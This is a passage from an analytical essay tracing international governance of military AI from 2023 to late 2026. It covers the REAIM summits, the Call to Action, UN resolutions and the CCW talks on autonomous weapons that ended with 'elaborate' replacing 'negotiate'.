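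American work on the declaration ended with the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published in February 2026. In July 2026, Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* described the United States as having suspended its efforts, even though the declaration had gained considerable support. Horowitz and Kahn suggest in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the REAIM summits could take over some of the training work. Governments usually have to give notice and explain themselves when they abandon a treaty, but the new administration could let the declaration lapse without doing either.

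### The critics

Campaigners for a treaty disliked both texts. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 200 non-governmental organisations, said the texts offered "vague and incoherent visions on the responsible use of military AI", without clear rules or limits on development and use. Safe Ground, an Australian group, called the whole summit a "missed opportunity", Gizmodo reported. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told Courthouse News that the Call to Action had no means of enforcement and added "extra language that further obscures a way toward a legally binding instrument".

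The campaigners criticised the United States declaration more harshly. Ousman Noor, who handled government relations for Stop Killer Robots, called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and worse than what the United States had said at the UN. He also saw it as an attempt to undermine work towards a treaty. The coalition objected that the declaration permits autonomous weapons without distinguishing acceptable ones from unacceptable ones. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch wrote that this was no time "to tinker with flawed political declarations".

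A week after the summit, on 23 and 24 February, Costa Rica held a regional conference on autonomous weapons, where more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states adopted the Belén Communiqué. They called for "the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument, with prohibitions and regulations" on autonomy in weapons, and held that it was "paramount to maintain meaningful human control". The Netherlands and the United States attended as observers. The following month, Bonnie Docherty and Wareham, both of Human Rights Watch, compared the conference with the summit in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. They argued that voluntary measures appeal to governments that oppose new law but want to look as if they are "doing something", and that the Dutch and American texts could lead to even more investment in autonomous weapons.

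The Belén Communiqué was not binding either, but it was stronger because the states that adopted it said what they wanted to negotiate. This was easier because they did not need the agreement of the countries developing the weapons. Docherty and Wareham name ten countries that are investing heavily in AI to develop such weapons, none in Latin America or the Caribbean. Six of the ten endorsed the Call to Action: Australia, China, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

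Lauren Sanders, a researcher at the University of Queensland who attended the summit, doubted that a treaty was the right tool. She told Courthouse News that states struggle to update treaties as fast as AI develops, and that technology with both civilian and military uses is very hard to regulate. The article mentions a Japanese system for sorting pastries that developers adapted within a few years to identify cancer cells. Sanders thought more export controls would be useful, but the Call to Action did not mention any, and in November the United States removed the only reference to exports from its declaration. Her doubts apply more to rules about AI as a technology than to a rule about who selects the target.

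### The ministers' reply

Four days after the summit, the D66 member of parliament Hammelburg asked Hoekstra and Ollongren why they had not sought a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate AI in the defence industry. They answered on 11 April that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach. They had wanted to move the subject up the international agenda and improve understanding of it, and so eventually contribute to stronger regulation. They considered this amply achieved, citing the attendance figures. Attendance shows that governments were interested, but not that they understood the subject better.

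The ministers added that the Call to Action committed a broad group of countries, including the biggest investors, the United States and China, to a process for using military AI responsibly. They saw no conflict with the Dutch wish for a ban, which they were still pursuing in the CCW. They wrote that there was little support for negotiations elsewhere and repeated their doubts about a treaty without the great military powers, all of which belonged to the CCW. When Hammelburg asked whether they would speak out more strongly for a ban, they restated their position from the June 2022 letter.

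The ministers have the stronger argument against the charge that a voluntary text gets in the way of a treaty. Ecuador, El Salvador and Palestine endorsed the Call to Action in February, and in May they joined eleven others in submitting a draft protocol on autonomous weapons to the expert group. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists the draft among the group's working papers. Austria, a leading advocate of a treaty, later ran one of the American working groups. The United States had opposed a treaty for years before it wrote its declaration, so the declaration can hardly explain its opposition. It also stayed in the talks, and in the same May session it and six allies proposed draft articles, including one on prohibited weapons. Noor was right, though, that the Americans were willing to say more in Geneva than in their declaration,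 which had nothing on prohibited weapons.

The ministers were also right that leaving the CCW lacked support. A majority of states wanted a binding instrument, but Bruun and colleagues found that in 2025 most still considered the CCW the best place to discuss it. Support for the CCW does not resolve Docherty and Wareham's main complaint, that Russia and a few others had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block negotiations since 2021. Hoekstra and Ollongren acknowledged only "complex decision-making" and promised to look for common ground and build coalitions. Hoekstra still had no answer to the problem, which Belhaj had raised with him in October 2022.

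The ministers also did not answer Dorsey on enforcement, which Hoekstra had treated as essential in that debate. He was talking about a ban then, and a dialogue may not need enforcement. But the ministers now presented the Call to Action as a commitment to a process that should make the use of military AI responsible, and they had no way to tell whether a country was keeping that commitment.

The case for a broad voluntary text is that only something so mild could have attracted both the United States and China. Both endorsed the Call to Action in 2023, when they would not both have endorsed a text calling for a ban. China's endorsement was the greater achievement because China did not join the American declaration. But both countries declined to endorse the third summit's text in February 2026, as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports.

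The claim also does not explain why the text had to be so mild. In 2019 the parties to the CCW, including the United States, China and Russia, had agreed by consensus that human responsibility for decisions to use weapons "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Russia was absent from the summit in The Hague, yet the endorsers there promised only to "work to ensure" something similar. Their promise covered all military AI, but they could have repeated the firmer 2019 sentence for weapons and added that talks on autonomous weapons belonged in the CCW. They would probably still have had the support of Washington and Beijing.

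## What followed the summit, from late 2023 to December 2026

Hoekstra left the foreign ministry for climate policy in September 2023, about half a year after the summit. Others have since spoken for the Netherlands on military AI, including Robert in den Bosch, its disarmament ambassador in Geneva. They inherited the planned Global Commission and the summit series, and took the subject to the UN General Assembly. In den Bosch also chaired the CCW's expert group during the three years it spent trying to write the outline of an agreement on autonomous weapons.

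### The Global Commission

Hoekstra had left the summit's open questions to this commission, which had a two-year mandate from the Dutch government, according to Just Security. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, ran its secretariat. Michael Horowitz, director of the research centre Perry World House, was one of the commissioners. HCSS says their report, *Responsible by Design*, took 18 months of work, so they probably began in early 2024, a year after the summit. The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, announced the report at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025.

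The report has three guiding principles, which Harjani and Liu summarise in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). International law applies to military AI. Armed forces and developers need a structured process for designing, developing and testing it over its whole life. The people who build and use it need support so that they can exercise "informed human agency", which roughly means that they understand a system well enough to make real choices about it. The commissioners then made five core recommendations:

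- Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law.
- Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life.
- Conclude a legally binding agreement to keep decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons under human control.
- Set up a permanent mechanism for dialogue.
- Create a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help states build capacity.

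Most governments could say they already follow the first two recommendations. The nuclear recommendation, however, is for a treaty with a clear limit, which Hoekstra had not called for in his speeches.

### Seoul and A Coruña

Governments argued about nuclear weapons at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. Its outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, lists 20 actions. Unlike the Call to Action, it includes language on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Just Security, that language was the main reason China refused to endorse the document. HCSS counts 63 endorsers, a few more than in The Hague.

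China, one of the two largest military powers, refused to endorse a text that named one specific limit, which is some evidence for the Dutch approach of 2023. The third summit, in A Coruña, is some evidence against that approach, because neither China nor the United States endorsed its text, Pathways to Action, even though it does not mention human control over nuclear weapons.

The Spanish government held this summit on 4 and 5 February 2026, after it had been postponed from the previous September. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 endorsed the text on the day. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the undated list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has 45, still fewer than at either earlier summit. Well over half of the 45 are European, and only four are African: Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal. Two likely critics of REAIM, Austria and Pakistan,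 endorsed this text. Both had wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons and were missing from the 2023 list. REAIM lost the support of the United States and China.

The endorsers agreed to 20 principles. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training. They would also share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security".

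Reuters reported from A Coruña that people at the summit gave several reasons for the low number. Some governments hesitated to sign anything jointly while relations between the United States and its European allies were so uncertain. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said others were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries do not. He said the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use. The endorsers of the Call to Action had described the same dilemma in 2023, and neither they nor Brekelmans had a solution.

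American policy had also changed. In January 2026 the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, published an AI strategy that mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. Just Security reports that the strategy allows "any lawful use" of AI and calls for "hard-nosed realism" instead of "utopian idealism". This policy gave the United States little reason to endorse another list of principles.

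Some observers thought that states now preferred to deal with the subject at the UN. Harjani and Liu call this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions. That doesn't quite settle the matter, since a government could support both tracks in principle and still decide that a UN vote was enough.

The text from A Coruña broadly follows the commission's three principles but only the first two of its five recommendations. It leaves out the nuclear treaty, the permanent dialogue and the network of experts. RSIS attributes the last two omissions to cost, since new bodies need funding. States' votes at the UN two months earlier help explain the nuclear omission.

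During the 2026 summit, Stop Killer Robots (2026) repeated that "unenforceable guidelines" were not enough and called for laws, citing the use of military AI in Gaza and Ukraine.

### The resolutions at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea had taken military AI to the UN General Assembly straight after the Seoul summit. Every UN member, including Russia, has a vote in the Assembly, so this answered one complaint about REAIM. Resolution 79/239 passed in 2024 by 159 votes to two, with the United States in favour. In it, states asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect the views of governments and others and report back. In his report the following year, he recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

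The two sponsors followed up with resolution 80/58, which provided for three days of informal talks in Geneva. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States changed sides and joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting against it. The United States said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology, as quoted in Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

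China voted in favour, but it was more cautious about nuclear weapons, as were all the other states that have them. Mexico had introduced a separate resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to nine, but every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. Britain, France and the United States were among the nine, although all three had pledged in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The reason may be that the resolution goes further than the pledge, covering the communications and warning systems around a decision as well as the decision itself. RSIS has a simpler explanation, that nuclear powers do not want anyone to set conditions on their arsenals. Either way, the commission's proposed treaty has almost no support from the states it would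 need to bind.

### Geneva, June 2026

The informal exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. The United States did not attend. Most states that attended wanted a permanent UN process on military AI, and many suggested an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join. Some of them thought it should focus on particular subjects, such as how to design responsible systems.

Russian delegates attended and attacked the REAIM summits, to which no host had invited them. They called REAIM "destructive" and described it as a narrow group's attempt to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. They said they would accept a dialogue if it worked by consensus and included all the big powers, and they proposed holding it in the UN Disarmament Commission. Just Security suggests this proposal may have been meant to cause trouble, because American objections had kept the commission from meeting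 formally in 2026. China supported a new UN process and criticised the United States, which was absent, for weak oversight of its AI companies.

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets during the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran between February and April 2026. Many participants in the UN discussions warned that such tools speed up decisions, leave less time for human judgment and could lead to errors that needlessly kill civilians. Software that helps people find targets is not in itself an autonomous weapon, so even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it. This is a good argument for the broad agenda Hoekstra chose in 2023. But none of the three REAIM texts forbids anything that US forces are known to have done with Maven, and the United States had declined to endorse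 the latest one.

Ideas for a response ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected anything binding. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-jin, suggested that states use the following months to work out what the General Assembly should do in the autumn.

Kenya announced at the meeting that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. In February it had been unclear whether there would be another summit. Just Security suggests that the organisers now need to work out what REAIM adds to the UN talks, and that they could start by giving countries of the global south better access to the companies developing the technology. The summits' main advantage has been that companies and researchers take part alongside governments, and here too the UN is catching up. Its disarmament research institute, UNIDIR,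 opened a centre on AI, peace and security in June. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that in October UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, announced a forum on military AI for people from "every relevant sector", along with voluntary guidelines for industry. Geiss said that all five major nuclear powers had helped to fund the centre, including the United States, which was boycotting another part of the UN's work on military AI.

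The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, met in October, a month before the CCW was due to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. The timing was awkward because many governments wanted to know the outcome of the CCW conference before committing to a new process on military AI. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in the committee for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The previous year's resolution on the subject had won 164 votes in the full Assembly, so support was holding steady.

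### The expert group under a Dutch chair

The expert group had a mandate for 2024 to 2026 to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The parties had not decided whether this instrument would be binding. In den Bosch gave the group a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of talks. It covered what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, how the law of war applies, what to prohibit or regulate, other measures to help states comply, and who is responsible.

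He also tried to move past the old dispute over meaningful human control by proposing the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The phrase suited Dutch policy, since Hoekstra and Ollongren had refused in 2022 to set one definition for every situation. In August 2025 the Netherlands and ten other European states submitted a paper that Bruun and colleagues cite for the view that the human involvement the law requires depends on the context. Most states liked the chair's phrase, but they disagreed about its legal force. Austria and Pakistan held that the law of war already implied a duty of human control, while the United States held that control and judgment were useful guidance but not a legal requirement.

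That September, 42 parties to the CCW said they were ready to move to negotiations based on the rolling text. The Netherlands was not among them, probably because its ambassador was the chair. The Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament recognised the "military necessity" of autonomous capabilities in *UNGA 1C80*, a statement to the First Committee that autumn, and called for "clear and technology-agnostic measures" where existing law was not enough.

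Hoekstra told the 2023 summit that states were "ahead of the future". In den Bosch was less confident by March 2026, when he told Reuters (2026) that states could be too late if they waited, and said, "We will be overtaken by technological developments".

The group finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. All 128 parties accepted its report, and the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called it an important step that the Netherlands had helped to shape, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The report describes lethal autonomous weapons and sets out restrictions on those that cannot comply with the law of war. It also affirms that compliance requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). If that reading is right, the chair won a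 real concession, since the United States had rejected this position a year earlier.

He also lost a good deal. Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes to widely supported parts of the text. The final version leaves out the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and all international law other than the law of war. It also no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Hoekstra and Ollongren had accepted the points on design and explainability in 2022.

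### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, more than half of its members. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and have a draft protocol ready that year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the CCW's review conference in November, then drafted a slower mandate, with 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028.

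In den Bosch had presented his group's report to the conference's preparatory committee in September, but a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, presided over the conference itself. When it opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda. Diplomats had expected a dispute over whether the European Union, an observer, could speak.

The rest of the week went into the wording of the mandate. The fullest account comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his sympathies are plain, but the sequence of drafts he gives is detailed:

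| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night, after several concessions | Negotiate | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
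| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

These changes matter because the CCW's binding rules take the form of protocols, whereas an "instrument" could be a political declaration. The word "negotiate" would have committed the parties to bargaining over a text, and Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The words "prohibitions and restrictions" were the last indication of what the instrument would contain, and Russia objected to them too. The parties can still turn the result into a binding protocol in 2028, but any one of them can block it.

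Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text over the week, but every specific refusal in his account of the final night came from Russia.

The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, which only allowed the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument. The parties have now agreed to elaborate the instrument itself and have set a date. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the parties were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

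Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could go to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, or write a treaty on their own, as others did on landmines and cluster munitions. Belgium, Brazil and Mexico, three of the four willing states that Van Dijk had suggested to Hoekstra in October 2022, were among the seven that proposed the negotiations in 2026.
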